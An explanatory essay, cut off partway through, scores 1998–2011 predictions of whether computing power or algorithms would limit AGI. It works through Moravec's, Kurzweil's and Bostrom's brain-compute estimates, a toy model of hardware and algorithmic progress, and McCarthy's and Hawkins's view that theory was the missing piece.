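# Hardware or Algorithms? Scoring Early Twenty-First-Century Predictions of What Would Limit AGI

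## What a bottleneck prediction says and how to score one

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a computer system able to do roughly the full range of intellectual work that people do. Between about 1998 and 2011, a few researchers and futurists expected one within decades, but they disagreed about what was missing. The roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil tied the date to the speed of computers. Others thought computers were already fast enough, or soon would be, but nobody knew what program to run on them. Still others thought the missing piece was knowledge of the everyday world, or a plan for fitting the parts of a mind together.

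Their aim was out of fashion. AI began with the goal of building thinking machines, but *Artificial General Intelligence*, an online introduction (Wang, 2007), describes how most of the field turned to special-purpose programs in the 1970s and 1980s, partly because the general problem had proved so hard. By 2000, some programs did very well at specific tasks, but none had general intelligence. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion in 1997, could only play chess.

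In about 2002, the AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book with the working title "Real AI". Goertzel recalls in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* that he thought this title too controversial and emailed friends for alternatives. Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, suggested "artificial general intelligence". (Mark Gubrud, a researcher in Maryland, had used the phrase in 1997, but Goertzel learned this only years later.) Goertzel and Pennachin published the book as *Artificial general intelligence* in 2007, giving the name to work that had kept "a very low profile", in their words. The field was small and had little funding. A 2006 workshop drew about 40 researchers, who by Wang's account did not agree on what AGI was or how to reach it. Most mainstream AI researchers did not share their outlook, so the AGI researchers started their own conference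 in 2008 and journal in 2009.

### The terms

Compute is the amount of calculation available or used, either in total or per second. Totals are measured in FLOP and rates in FLOP/s, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. Moravec used an older unit of speed, MIPS, or millions of instructions per second. Price-performance is the computing speed a fixed sum of money buys.

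The difference between a rate and a total matters because current AI systems use compute both for training, which produces a model, and for inference, which runs it. Many early forecasts rested on a brain-equivalence estimate, a figure for the computing power needed to match a human brain. That figure is normally a rate, so it bears on the compute needed to run a mind but leaves out the compute needed to produce one.

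Algorithms are the methods a program follows, including its methods for learning. Algorithmic progress is improvement in methods that lets people get the same result with less compute. For trained models, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, define algorithmic efficiency as the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability, so halving the compute doubles the efficiency. Data is the text, images and other records from which a system learns. In the years around 2000, people talked about knowledge as often as data, meaning facts and rules that somebody might have to write down for the machine.

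"Architecture" has two easily confused senses. A cognitive architecture is a designed arrangement of parts, such as memory, planning and perception, meant to make up a whole mind. ACT-R and Soar, two long-running academic projects, are examples. A network architecture is the pattern of connections inside a neural network, a program in which training adjusts the links between many simple units. The transformer, published in 2017 and used in most language models, is a network architecture. AGI researchers who complained in 2005 that the field lacked an architecture usually meant a cognitive architecture.

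### Two lines that cross

Most of the dispute fits a simple model, which Yudkowsky (2021) sets out in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* through an imagined argument with Moravec. (Eliezer Yudkowsky writes on the risks of AI and had taken part in the dispute since the 1990s.) In this model, the computing power available to builders rises over time, while the computing power an AGI would require falls, because knowledge of how to build one accumulates and people seldom lose it. AGI becomes possible when the available computing power reaches the amount required.

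Take an invented world in which the largest computer that an AI project can afford runs at $10^{14+0.5t}$ FLOP/s, where $t$ is the number of years from now. It starts at $10^{14}$ and gets about 3.2 times faster each year. With today's methods an AGI would need $10^{20}$ FLOP/s, a million times more, but methods improve, and the requirement after $t$ years is $10^{20-0.25t}$. It shrinks by a factor of about 1.8 each year. The lines cross when

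$$14 + 0.5t = 20 - 0.25t,$$

which gives $t = 8$. In year 8 the project can afford $10^{18}$ FLOP/s and needs exactly that. If methods had stood still, hardware would have had to climb all the way to $10^{20}$, and the crossing would have come in year 12. If hardware had stood still, methods would have had to bring the requirement down to $10^{14}$, and that takes until year 24.

Yudkowsky wrote down this model to argue that nobody in the real world could name the date, although anyone in the model's world who knew both lines could. The date depends on how fast hardware grows, how fast knowledge grows, and how much hardware each level of knowledge requires. Of these three, we have a graph only for hardware growth.

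Another way to do the same calculation is to multiply physical compute by the efficiency gained from better algorithms, which gives effective compute. Over the eight years, hardware contributes a factor of $10^4$ and algorithms contribute $10^2$, which together close the millionfold gap. Researchers now use this measure for real systems, as in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), but a single number leaves out a lot. *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation might affect the economy, lists some of the omissions. Better algorithms may help more at large scales than at small ones. They may also reduce the compute needed for existing abilities faster than they make new abilities possible, and a forecast of AGI depends on the new abilities.

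The invented lines are also independent of each other, but real ones probably are not, because researchers need compute to run the experiments that lead to better methods. In the invented world, halving the growth of hardware slows the closing of the gap by a third. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models algorithmic research as dependent on compute, and in that model halving compute growth slows progress by about 45 percent, even when the work of human researchers counts as a separate input. Measurements in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) also suggest that algorithmic progress depends on compute, since much of the recorded gain in efficiency may come from a few methods whose benefits appear only as models get larger. So the year-24 date for a world with frozen hardware is surely too early.

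### Scarce, last, or most useful

People who call something the bottleneck may mean that it is scarce now, that it will arrive last, or that more of it would help most. In the invented world, these three claims are not all true of the same thing.

In year 0 the project is short of compute by a factor of a million, given its methods, which is equivalent to saying that its methods are a million times too wasteful, given its compute. An engineer who complains about the machines and one who complains about the ideas are describing the same gap. A compute shortage can also mean that buyers want more than sellers have, which can happen within months. Albergotti (2026), in *The compute bottleneck could be good for tech innovation*, reported in April 2026 that leading AI laboratories feared they had bought too little compute, whereas late in 2025 the talk had been of a bubble and overspending. Second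 Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) describes rents for four-year-old chips rising sharply after a long fall. Such a shortage is real, but it is poor evidence about a date ten or twenty years away.

The claim that one input will arrive last requires a threshold for each input. The model has only two lines that keep moving until they meet, so a forecaster has to add a threshold. Suppose a forecaster believes that a brain runs at $10^{16}$ FLOP/s and that this is enough once the right program exists. Hardware reaches that speed in year 4 and AGI arrives in year 8, so this forecaster sees four years in which machines are fast enough but the right program doesn't exist. In the same history, a forecaster who puts the brain at $10^{19}$ FLOP/s sees AGI arrive two years before hardware was due to reach that speed.

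The forecaster with the lower figure sees a hardware overhang, meaning that enough computing power for AGI exists but the methods to use it do not. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* (2018), a page by a group that studies AI forecasting, uses the term for a situation in which there is enough hardware to run many powerful systems at once by the time the software exists. LessWrong's *Computing Overhang*, an entry on a forum where much of this debate took place, uses it for a situation in which a new method exploits existing machines far better than the old ones did. Both definitions fit a world where knowledge advances in a sudden jump. If methods stood still for ten years and one discovery then cut the requirement from $10^{20}$ to $10^{15}$ FLOP/s, the project would own $10^{19}$ FLOP/s, enough to run ten thousand AGIs on the first day.

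The forum post *taboo compute overhang* objects that the statement "we already have enough hardware" is nearly empty, because very little hardware would be enough with good enough methods. This seems right, since a compute overhang exists only relative to some set of methods. A forecaster who claims there is one should name those methods, or at least say how far off they are.

That leaves the claim that more of an input would help most. Here the answer depends on what "more" means.

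| Change to the invented world | AGI possible in year |
| --- | --- |
| None | 8 |
| No hardware growth | 24 |
| No algorithmic progress | 12 |
| Ten times the compute from the start | 6.7 |
| Methods ten times as efficient from the start | 6.7 |
| Hardware four years ahead of schedule | 5.3 |
| Methods four years ahead of schedule | 6.7 |

Stopping hardware progress would delay AGI by sixteen years and stopping algorithmic progress would delay it by four, so by this measure hardware looks four times as important. A tenfold improvement in either would bring AGI forward by the same sixteen months. Moving hardware four years ahead of schedule would save twice as much time as doing the same for algorithms.

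The schedule test is the most useful one for judging old forecasts, because the forecasters argued about when things would come. On that test, a bottleneck is the input whose earlier arrival would have brought the result forward most, with the other inputs unchanged. Compute is therefore the bottleneck in the invented world. It is the faster of the two inputs, so a year's worth of it closes more of the gap, and getting it a year early brings the result forward more. This may feel backwards, since people tend to blame the slower input.

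### Why inputs that multiply have no single true bottleneck

The table's disagreements reflect a general problem with dividing credit between joint causes. *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (Lewontin 2006), a geneticist's paper first published in 1974, illustrates it with two men building a wall. If both lay bricks, counting the bricks gives each man's share. But if one man only makes mortar and his partner sets the bricks in it, the amounts of mortar and brick in the finished wall tell us nothing about who contributed more. Compute and algorithms are like the mortar and the bricks because neither produces anything without the other.

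There are ways around this problem, but they give different answers. Taking logarithms turns multiplication into addition, so in the invented world hardware gets credit for four of the six factors of ten, or two-thirds. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) uses Shapley values, which average what each input adds over every order in which the inputs could come. Suppose we apply this to the raw growth in effective compute, starting from one unit. Hardware alone multiplies effective compute by 10,000, methods alone by 100, and both together by 1,000,000. If hardware comes first, it adds 9,999 units and methods then add 990,000. If methods come first, they add 99 and hardware then adds 999,900. Averaged over the two orders, hardware gets 50.5 percent of the credit and methods get 49.5 percent, even though the history is the same one that gave hardware two-thirds under logarithms.

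Whether hardware or algorithms look more important also depends on the level of performance being considered. In a comment under Yudkowsky's essay, the AI researcher Paul Christiano compared the program that won the 1995 computer chess championship with a modern one. Modern algorithms could have won that championship with about one-fiftieth of the winner's compute. Modern hardware would have cut the cost of winning by far more than a thousandfold, so hardware looks like the larger cause. But software looks far more important for reaching the 2015 standard of play, because the old program basically could not reach it on any amount of hardware.

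Christiano's chess case also shows where the multiplying model fails. When inputs multiply, enough of one can always make up for a shortage of the other, so neither is strictly a bottleneck. A true bottleneck requires inputs that complement each other, like engines and wheels in a car factory, where more engines are useless once the wheels run out. Cunningham and colleagues treat whether inputs are complements as the deciding question for AI research. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$. Inputs are substitutes when $\sigma$ is above 1 and complements when it is below 1, and the multiplying model is the case where $\sigma = 1$. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) applies this measure to the compute and mental labor used to find new algorithms.

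The same question applies to compute and algorithms in a finished system. Vanessa Kosoy, another commenter on the essay, asked whether chatbots in the style of Eliza, a scripted program from the 1960s, could compete with the language model GPT-3 at any scale. Presumably they could not. Mark Xu suggested in reply that each algorithm improves with more compute over some range, beyond which returns diminish steeply, and that new algorithms mainly extend the range. If Xu is right, compute and algorithms can substitute for each other within an algorithm's range but complement each other beyond it. Two forecasters who named different bottlenecks could then both be right, one about 2003 and the other about 2013.

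### Four marks

The question "was it hardware or algorithms?" has no single answer, so a fair score has to judge four parts of a forecast separately, because each can be right or wrong independently of the others.

The quantity in a prediction is the easiest part to check. If a forecaster predicted how much computing speed a thousand dollars would buy by a certain year, that was a claim about supply, and price records show whether the forecaster was right. Claims about how much compute AGI requires are harder to check, because the first system to succeed shows only that the amount it used was enough, not whether a tenth of that amount would also have been enough.

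The mark for order is based on which input the forecaster expected to be ready first and which last. It applies only if the forecaster said in advance what "ready" meant, and the example of the $10^{16}$ and $10^{19}$ believers shows why. A forecast that names no threshold gets neither a good nor a bad mark for order.

Mechanism covers how the forecaster thought progress would happen, such as by running known methods on bigger machines, copying the brain, or writing down common sense one fact at a time. The evidence for scoring it is how people built the systems that worked.

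Most people remember the date, but it is the least informative of the four. It also depends heavily on the definition of AGI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organization RAND, cites one survey of AI researchers whose median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labor. The report also notes that the field lacks resolved forecasts that could be used to calibrate new ones.

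A date can be right by luck as well. A forecaster in the invented world might be sure that AGI takes $10^{18}$ FLOP/s, that this figure never changes, and that the methods of year 0 are already good enough. Hardware reaches $10^{18}$ FLOP/s in year 8, and AGI appears. The forecaster gets full marks for quantity and date but none for mechanism, because AGI also depended on better methods. The methods of year 0 would have needed a hundred times as much computing power.

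## The case that computing power sets the pace

In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) estimated how much computing power a human mind needs and predicted that cheap machines would offer it in the 2020s. He thought AI methods improved about as fast as the computers available to researchers, so anyone could estimate when human-level AI would arrive by tracking hardware progress.

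His evidence came from robot vision, his own field at Carnegie Mellon University. Thirty years of work in the field had given him a rough scale. At 1 MIPS a program could follow a white line. At 10 MIPS it could follow a complicated gray patch, as cruise missiles did, and at 100 MIPS it could follow a road. He expected 1,000 MIPS to be enough for a coarse sense of three-dimensional space. He estimated that finding objects in clutter would take 10,000 MIPS, because programs running at 10 MIPS could already do it in an hour or so. His data went no further, so to get from robot vision to a human mind, he needed a way to estimate how much computing power was equivalent to a given amount of nerve tissue.

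### From the retina to the brain

Moravec took his conversion factor from the retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Biologists understood it unusually well, and programmers had already written software that did much the same job.

The retina is connected to the brain by about a million nerve fibers. Each fiber carries a signal about one small patch of the image, marking an edge or a movement there, and the retina seems to process about ten such images per second. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement in comparable video. Doing the retina's job therefore takes

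$$10^6 \times 10 \times 100 = 10^9$$

instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS. The human brain, at 1,500 cubic centimeters, is about 100,000 times as large as the retina. If the rest of the brain does as much computing for its size, matching it takes 100 million MIPS, or $10^{14}$ instructions per second.

Moravec's estimate comes to 1,000 instructions per second for each of the brain's 100 billion neurons. He granted that this is probably too few to simulate a real neuron, which can fire 1,000 precisely timed pulses per second. His figure was for very efficient programs that reproduce what groups of about a thousand neurons do together, much as the vision programs did the retina's job without copying its cells. The estimate therefore assumes that somebody knows how to write such programs for the whole brain.

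The step from retina to brain is also shaky. In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (Hanson, 1998), an exchange between Moravec and several readers, the computational neuroscientist Anders Sandberg doubted that a flat, highly specialized tissue could stand in for the dense network of the cortex. Measured by neuron count instead of volume, the brain is only 1,000 to 10,000 times the size of the retina, which would cut the estimate to between 1 million and 10 million MIPS. (Sandberg wrote that this made Moravec's figure too small, but it would make it too large.) Sandberg's second method, counting the signals between small columns of cells in the cortex, gave 10 billion MIPS, a hundred times Moravec's figure.

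Moravec replied that volume is the better guide, since evolution can make two small neurons as easily as one twice the size. He added that counting signals measures "the fuss" of a computation rather than its result. He accepted that the retina might do either more or less computing for its size than the rest of the brain.

His own estimate had risen over time. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, recalled getting $10^{12}$ operations per second in the 1970s by comparing switching in the brain with switching in circuits. In the mid-1980s he scaled up from the retina by neuron count and got $10^{13}$, and in the 1990s he scaled by volume instead and got $10^{14}$. The forecast date changed much less. In the mid-1980s he expected a $10,000 computer to reach the required speed by about 2020 or 2030. His later forecast was for a computer ten times as fast at a tenth of the price,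 but the date was still about 2030 because computing costs had started to fall faster.

Moravec checked his estimate of the brain's computing power against Deep Blue's chess match with the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Deep Blue examined 200 million positions per second, and chess programs on ordinary computers used about 16,000 instructions per position. Deep Blue was therefore doing the work of a computer with about 3 million MIPS, one-thirtieth of the estimate for a brain. The match had been close, so if the estimate was right, Kasparov must have been applying about one-thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. Moravec found that plausible. The check is weak, because nobody had measured how much of a brain goes into chess, and one-tenth or one-three-hundredth might have seemed just as plausible.

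### Thirty years at 1 MIPS

Anyone who thinks computing power sets the pace of AI has to explain why AI made so little progress between 1960 and 1990, when, by Moravec's figures, general computing power grew a hundred thousandfold. He argued that almost none of this growth reached AI researchers.

In *Power and Presence*, a summary of a chapter from his next book, Moravec (1998) compared the prices and speeds of the computers AI researchers used from the mid-1960s to the late 1980s. In the mid-1960s, when American defense spending was lavish after the launch of Sputnik, they used $10 million computers. They had $1 million machines in the 1970s, $100,000 minicomputers in the early 1980s, and $10,000 workstations in the late 1980s. All of these ran at roughly 1 MIPS, which Moravec rated as the brainpower of an insect, because the money available for each machine fell as fast as the price of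 computing.

By 1990 a personal computer costing $1,000 could do 1 MIPS, and researchers had no reason to buy anything cheaper, so from then on falling prices gave them more power. An individual AI program could use 30 MIPS by 1994 and 500 MIPS by 1998, and in those years machines began to read text, recognize speech and drive across country. In 1996 a theorem-proving program called EQP ran for five weeks on a 50-MIPS computer and found a proof that mathematicians had failed to find for sixty years.

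Chess programs kept improving through the decades when the rest of AI stood still. This exception fits the pattern, because computer companies liked the publicity and had lent their best machines to chess programmers since the 1960s. Moravec credited the programs' rise to "a handful of good ideas", stored openings and endings, careful tuning, and above all a ten-million-fold increase in the number of move sequences the machines could explore.

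The economist Robin Hanson asked whether progress was supposed to depend on the typical researcher's computer or on the best one that any researcher had. In the first case, he pointed out, the field could speed up by firing most of its researchers and buying supercomputers for the rest. In the second, Moravec needed to show how fast the best computer was. Some AI laboratories had owned Connection Machines, which were large parallel computers, and Hanson thought they had used them before 1990.

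Moravec answered that in 1992 he had spent a sabbatical at the company that made the Connection Machine, trying half a dozen ways to run his robot program on 4,096 processors. He never got more than about 40 MIPS out of the machine, while the workstation on his desk did 20. He reckoned that the firings, with all the equipment going to one percent of AI sites, would put those sites about seven years ahead, but that the political fallout would probably cut the field's funding by 90 percent. Hanson replied that, by Moravec's own logic, this would have been a good trade even with that cut.

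### Big computers for training, small ones for use

According to Moravec, the best programs at 1 MIPS were carefully tuned by hand. At 100 MIPS, a program could compare its input with a wide range of hypotheses, and it had so many adjustable numbers that a learning procedure set them better than "overburdened programmers" could.

He saw this happen in programs that read printed text. In the late 1980s, when common computers reached 10 MIPS, these programs relied on hand-built detectors for parts of letters. Once computers passed 100 MIPS, some programs could learn unusual typefaces from examples. Speech recognition developed the same way. In 1992 a group at Carnegie Mellon demonstrated Sphinx II, which could understand any English speaker within a vocabulary of several thousand words. It ran on a 15-MIPS workstation with another 100 MIPS of specialized circuitry. It had also learned from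 hundreds of hours of speech recorded by thousands of volunteers, so training data had become more plentiful along with computing power.

Moravec also inferred from the size of the human genome that people learn most of what is in their brains. The genome has only a few billion bits, far too few to specify the connections of 100 billion neurons. Robots would have an advantage in learning, because what one robot learns can be copied to all the others. He expected manufacturers to train their programs on factory computers perhaps a thousand times as powerful as anything that would fit in a robot, then copy the results into large numbers of robots with modest processors.

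That is close to the modern division between training and inference, and the figure of $10^{14}$ covers only inference. A factory computer a thousand times as fast as a robot's human-level processor would run at $10^{17}$ instructions per second, but Moravec didn't make this calculation or say how long the training would take.

He expected human-level AI only once computers that were fast enough also became cheap. The best supercomputers of 1998 were within a factor of a hundred of his estimate of the brain's computing power, and he thought their successors would pass it within ten years. But those machines cost tens of millions of dollars, and physicists needed them for simulations that nothing else could run. He thought nobody would use one to make a single artificial human when so many people were already available. Human-level machines would make economic sense only when they cost less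 than people, "say when their 'brains' cost about $1,000".

The price trend then gives a date for personal computers to reach 100 million MIPS. They did about 100 MIPS in 1997, so they needed to get a million times faster, which takes twenty doublings. Computing power for a given price had doubled every two years after the war and every 18 months in the 1980s, and by the late 1990s it seemed to be doubling every year. Twenty doublings from 1997 would end in 2017 at one a year, or in 2027 at one every 18 months. Moravec predicted that home computers would reach 100 million MIPS before 2030.

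Many engineers thought the trend would end well before that. Moravec pointed out that experienced engineers had also warned in the mid-1970s that chips were near their limits, and progress had then sped up. Solutions had existed in research laboratories for years, and companies paid to develop them when they became necessary. He thought existing techniques could sustain the trend for another decade, after which components based on quantum effects would start to replace them.

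In his article *Rise of the Robots*, he predicted robots with roughly the mind of a lizard by 2010 and with human intellectual abilities by 2040. The second date allowed at least ten years for the rest of the work after a $1,000 computer matched the brain's computing power.

### Kurzweil's curves

Kurzweil (2005) made the same kind of argument in *The Singularity Is Near*, with more estimates and a faster schedule. His Singularity is a period of change so rapid that it transforms human life, as people merge with machines far more intelligent than they are. He predicted it for 2045 and expected human-level machines well before then.

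Kurzweil gave three estimates of the brain's computing power. For the first, he scaled Moravec's retina calculation by weight instead of volume and also got about $10^{14}$ calculations per second. The second was based on hearing. The researcher Lloyd Watts had modeled the parts of the brain that locate sounds and judged that matching their performance takes $10^{11}$ calculations per second. Those parts contain at least 0.1 percent of the brain's neurons, so the whole brain again comes to about $10^{14}$. The third estimate, based on a simulation of 10,000 neurons in the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain, was $10^{15}$.

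Kurzweil thought the agreement between these figures supported all of them, but each one scales up a small, well-understood piece of tissue to the whole brain. If the parts that do abstract thinking work differently, all three could be wrong in the same direction. He left a margin by using $10^{16}$ in his forecasts. He gave $10^{19}$ for copying a particular person's mind, which might require simulating the details of every neuron.

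He also argued that errors in these figures hardly matter. If the brain needed a thousand times more computation than he thought, the Singularity would come only about eight years later, and a millionfold error would delay it by about fifteen years. This follows from rapid exponential growth in computing power, but it applies only to the wait for hardware.

In 2005 personal computers could do a little over $10^9$ calculations per second, and Kurzweil projected that they would reach $10^{16}$ by 2025, a bit more than 23 doublings in 20 years. He put the doubling time then at about a year but expected it to keep shrinking, because he thought cheaper computing would attract more money for improving computers. He also thought specialized chips and the idle capacity of computers on the internet would let $1,000 buy the equivalent of a human brain by around 2020. He expected supercomputers to reach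 that level around 2010.

Kurzweil called hardware capacity "necessary but not sufficient" for producing a mind and thought the software of intelligence was "even more critical". He planned to get that software by reverse-engineering the brain, working out how each region works and rebuilding its methods in a computer. Researchers already had models of a couple dozen of the brain's several hundred regions, and the resolution of brain scans was doubling every year.

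Kurzweil thought the job was manageable because the brain's initial design has to fit in the genome, which he put at 30 to 100 million bytes once the repetition is removed. The basic wiring of the cerebellum, for example, is encoded once and repeated billions of times in the brain. He expected good software models of human intelligence by the mid-2020s, and computers that could pass the Turing test by the end of that decade. To pass, a machine has to hold a conversation that a judge cannot tell from a human's.

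### Bostrom's range

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a more guarded version of the argument. Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, outlined a case for expecting machines much smarter than the best human brains, in practically every field, by about 2033. Where Moravec had scaled up one piece of the brain, Bostrom counted the signals in all of it. There are about $10^{11}$ neurons, each with about 5,000 connections, and each connection carries about 100 signals per second at roughly 5 bits per signal:

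$$10^{11} \times (5 \times 10^3) \times 10^2 \times 5 = 2.5 \times 10^{17}.$$

He rounded this to $10^{17}$ operations per second and treated it as an upper bound, because large groups of neurons often fire together and much of that activity may be redundant. He used Moravec's $10^{14}$ as the lower bound.

Bostrom saw that the right figure depends on what people know about the brain. The lower figure applies only if they can replace groups of a thousand neurons with something simpler. He thought that anyone who knew enough to simulate the brain neuron by neuron would probably also have found some of these shortcuts. But if finding them required a working simulation of the whole brain, they would come too late to help build the first human-level AI.

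The fastest supercomputer at the end of 1997 did $1.5 \times 10^{12}$ operations per second. If speed doubled every 12 to 18 months, the best supercomputers would reach the lower bound between 2004 and 2008 and the upper bound between 2015 and 2024. AI laboratories might have to wait up to ten more years for comparable machines. Bostrom trusted Moore's law, the steady doubling of computer speed, to predict only about the next fifteen years. Beyond that, he said, forecasters would have to look directly at what is physically possible.

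Like Kurzweil, Bostrom wanted to base the software on the brain, but he needed to know much less about it. Kurzweil's plan called for detailed models of several hundred brain regions. Bostrom thought the brain might use as few as two or three learning rules, and that a network with those rules, a suitable starting structure and plenty of sensory input could learn the rest as a child does.

Bostrom's main evidence was the flexibility of the cortex. When experimenters rerouted visual signals to the hearing area of newborn ferrets, that area became sensitive to visual features. People who have been blind from an early age use their visual cortex to read Braille. If regions acquire their functions through experience, engineers don't have to copy each one. Bostrom admitted that the plan would run into difficulty if every mental ability turned out to depend on its own complicated inborn wiring.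 He estimated that neuroscientists would need about fifteen years, until 2012, to find the basic principles, and called this "a wild guess".

### Does a hardware date imply a software date?

All three forecasters gave separate dates for the machine and the mind.

| | Speed of a brain, per second | Hardware ready | Where the software comes from | Date for the mind |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
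| Moravec | $10^{14}$ | $1,000 machine before 2030 | Learning, plus trial and error by a growing robot industry | By 2040 |
| Kurzweil | $10^{16}$ | Supercomputer around 2010, $1,000 machine around 2020 | Models of every brain region | By the end of the 2020s |
| Bostrom | $10^{14}$ to $10^{17}$ | Supercomputer between 2004 and 2024 | A few learning rules taken from the brain | A case for about 2033 |

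The dates for hardware are based on price and speed records, but critics noticed at the time that the dates for software were not based on any comparable record.

Hanson objected to Moravec's choice of examples, which were chess, vision, speech and handwriting. Hanson argued that many AI researchers had avoided these fields because they seemed to need so much computing power, and had gone into fields where they thought what they lacked was knowledge. If those researchers were right, faster computers would help them little, and progress in chess was no guide to progress in AI as a whole.

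Moravec replied that these researchers had made "a giant mistake" in trying to capture only the conscious surface of thought. He said most human intelligence is unconscious and takes enormous computing power and terabytes of knowledge. Hanson asked whether faster computers would also speed up gathering that knowledge. Moravec conceded that other bottlenecks would appear if a few researchers suddenly got vastly more computing power, but under current conditions he still thought "computer power is the pacing factor for AI". He expected the knowledge to come from a commercial robot industry, whose machines would have to deal with the physical world to be worth buying.

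A few days later Moravec sent a small model. Suppose 1,000 researchers each have a 100-MIPS computer, AI needs 100 million MIPS, and the cost of computing halves every year. They succeed in year 20. If the field instead keeps only ten of them and gives each a supercomputer costing $10 million a year, there is enough power by year 14. But Moravec wrote that many discoveries depend on luck, and that "luck depends on having enough lottery tickets", so he didn't believe ten people could make all the necessary discoveries by then.

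This answer changed the argument by adding a second input to the model, the number of attempts, and Moravec had a curve only for the first, computing power. Hanson asked how many attempts AI would take and how the rate of attempts depended on researchers and machines. He also pointed out that if extra researchers were always as productive as the first ones, the best plan would be to stop all research until the hardware became cheap enough and then hire millions of people.

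Another commentator, the systems architect Dan Clemmensen, drew the opposite conclusion from Moravec's chess figure. He guessed that less than $6,000 worth of reprogrammable chips could match Deep Blue's special circuits and also do other jobs. In that case, the hardware for human-level AI already existed in 1998, and only "a small matter of programming" remained. Moravec agreed that specialized hardware sometimes helps but thought the advantage might not last. He noted that Motorola was leaving the hardware modem business because ordinary computers could do the same job in software. He looked forward to seeing how much programmable chips would contribute to AI.

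Jaron Lanier, a pioneer of virtual reality, raised the same objection, complaining that people like Kurzweil assumed they would "just figure out the software" somehow. Kurzweil replied in part of a chapter that reverse-engineering the brain was a specific plan. He added that software was improving too. By his estimate, programmers' productivity doubled about every six years, and between 1945 and 1985 better algorithms had cut the work needed to solve one standard physics problem by a factor of 300,000. But he said his forecast did not rely on these efficiency gains, because hardware would keep improving anyway.

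AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015) points out a remaining gap in Kurzweil's plan. He argued that knowledge of the brain was growing exponentially, but he never measured how long it would take to learn the rest or compared the pace of that learning with the pace of hardware progress. If scans get twice as sharp every year, we can predict how sharp they will be in 2025, but not whether that will be sharp enough to show how a brain thinks.

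Bostrom mostly granted the objection. In *When Machines Outsmart Humans* (2000), he expressed high confidence that brain-level hardware would arrive but called the software problem "harder to analyse in a rigorous way". He argued only that both problems might be solved within fifty years and that nobody should rule this out. In October 2005, IBM's Blue Gene/L supercomputer was running at $2.6 \times 10^{14}$ operations per second, above Moravec's figure for the brain, but Bostrom noted in a postscript to his 1998 paper that general AI seemed to have had no dramatic breakthrough. In a March 2008 postscript, he explained that he had outlined a case for superintelligence by 2033 without meaning to deny that there was a case against it, and he put the probability of superintelligence by then at less than 50 percent.

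## The case that the missing piece was algorithms

By Moravec's estimate, IBM had a computer as powerful as a human brain in 2005, but nobody knew what program would make it think. This did not surprise people who thought AI was short of algorithms, though they disagreed about how serious the shortage was. Some thought computers had been good enough for years but the field lacked a basic theory of intelligence. Legg thought the right algorithms were already taking shape in machine learning and would probably be ready within a decade. Pessimists expected chips to keep improving much faster than software or our understanding of minds.

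### Fast enough since the 1970s

John McCarthy, a Stanford computer scientist, ran the 1956 workshop where AI got its name. In *What Is Artificial Intelligence?*, a question-and-answer introduction for general readers, McCarthy (2007) gave his opinion that the computers of thirty years earlier were "fast enough if only we knew how to program them". By Moravec's figures, AI researchers in about 1977 worked with about 1 MIPS, so McCarthy was in effect saying that a mind could run on a hundred-millionth of the computing power Moravec thought it needed. McCarthy gave no calculation to support this.

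McCarthy blamed the programmers because he thought a program's abilities depend on which mechanisms of thought its designers understand well enough to write down. Programs in 2007 had some abilities that children don't usually develop until their teens, but lacked some that two-year-olds have. He took this as a sign that the designers' understanding was patchy, since the programs had plenty of speed and memory. But Moravec could explain the same pattern by a lack of speed, because he thought seeing and moving, which two-year-olds do well, took far more computing power than a teenager's conscious reasoning.

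McCarthy also wrote that if a program needs a lot of computation to match a person, its designers don't understand how to do the task efficiently. His main example was chess. Researchers had called it the fruit fly of AI, a simple case for studying thought, but then they built programs that won by examining enormous numbers of positions. McCarthy compared this to geneticists breeding fruit flies for racing.

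In the board game Go, the same approach had produced very bad players. People divide a Go position into parts, analyze each part, and work out how they affect each other. They do this in chess too, but Deep Blue could make up for lacking this ability by doing many millions of times as much computation as a person. McCarthy called the failure at Go a "scandalous weakness" that researchers would sooner or later overcome.

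His rule is hard to test with bigger computers, because he would count both their failures and any successes that took a lot of computation as evidence of ignorance. But he also made a testable prediction that once people understood the mechanisms better, they would build human-level chess programs that did far less computation.

McCarthy refused to give a date for human-level AI because he thought it needed new fundamental ideas, and nobody can predict when those will come. In an undated talk, *AI will be simple*, he imagined the textbook that would finally explain how to build AI. He said the hardest part to write would be the explanation of why nobody had thought of it 200 years earlier. Even simple ideas can take a long time to find. Leibniz invented binary numbers, but Boole didn't invent propositional calculus, the simple logic of "and", "or" and "not", until 150 years later.

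Jeff Hawkins, who founded the handheld-computer company Palm, also thought that AI lacked a theory, and he looked for one in the brain. His book *On Intelligence* (2004) pointed out that a person can recognize a cat in a photograph in about half a second. Neurons are so slow that a signal can pass through a chain of only about a hundred of them in that time, whereas a computer might need billions of steps for the same task. Hawkins concluded that the brain retrieves answers from memory instead of computing them. In his theory, the cortex stores sequences of patterns and uses them to predict what will come next, and every region of it runs the same basic algorithm.

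The hundred-step figure is weaker evidence than it looks because it measures only the number of sequential steps, not how many neurons work at the same time. The brain could still be doing an enormous amount of total computation.

### Something nobody has thought of

The roboticist Rodney Brooks of MIT took computing power more seriously as an explanation. In *The relationship between matter and life*, an essay in *Nature*, Brooks (2001) asked why AI programs seemed less aware than even a simple animal. He considered whether researchers had a few settings wrong, their models were too simple, their computers were too slow, or they were missing something that nobody had yet imagined.

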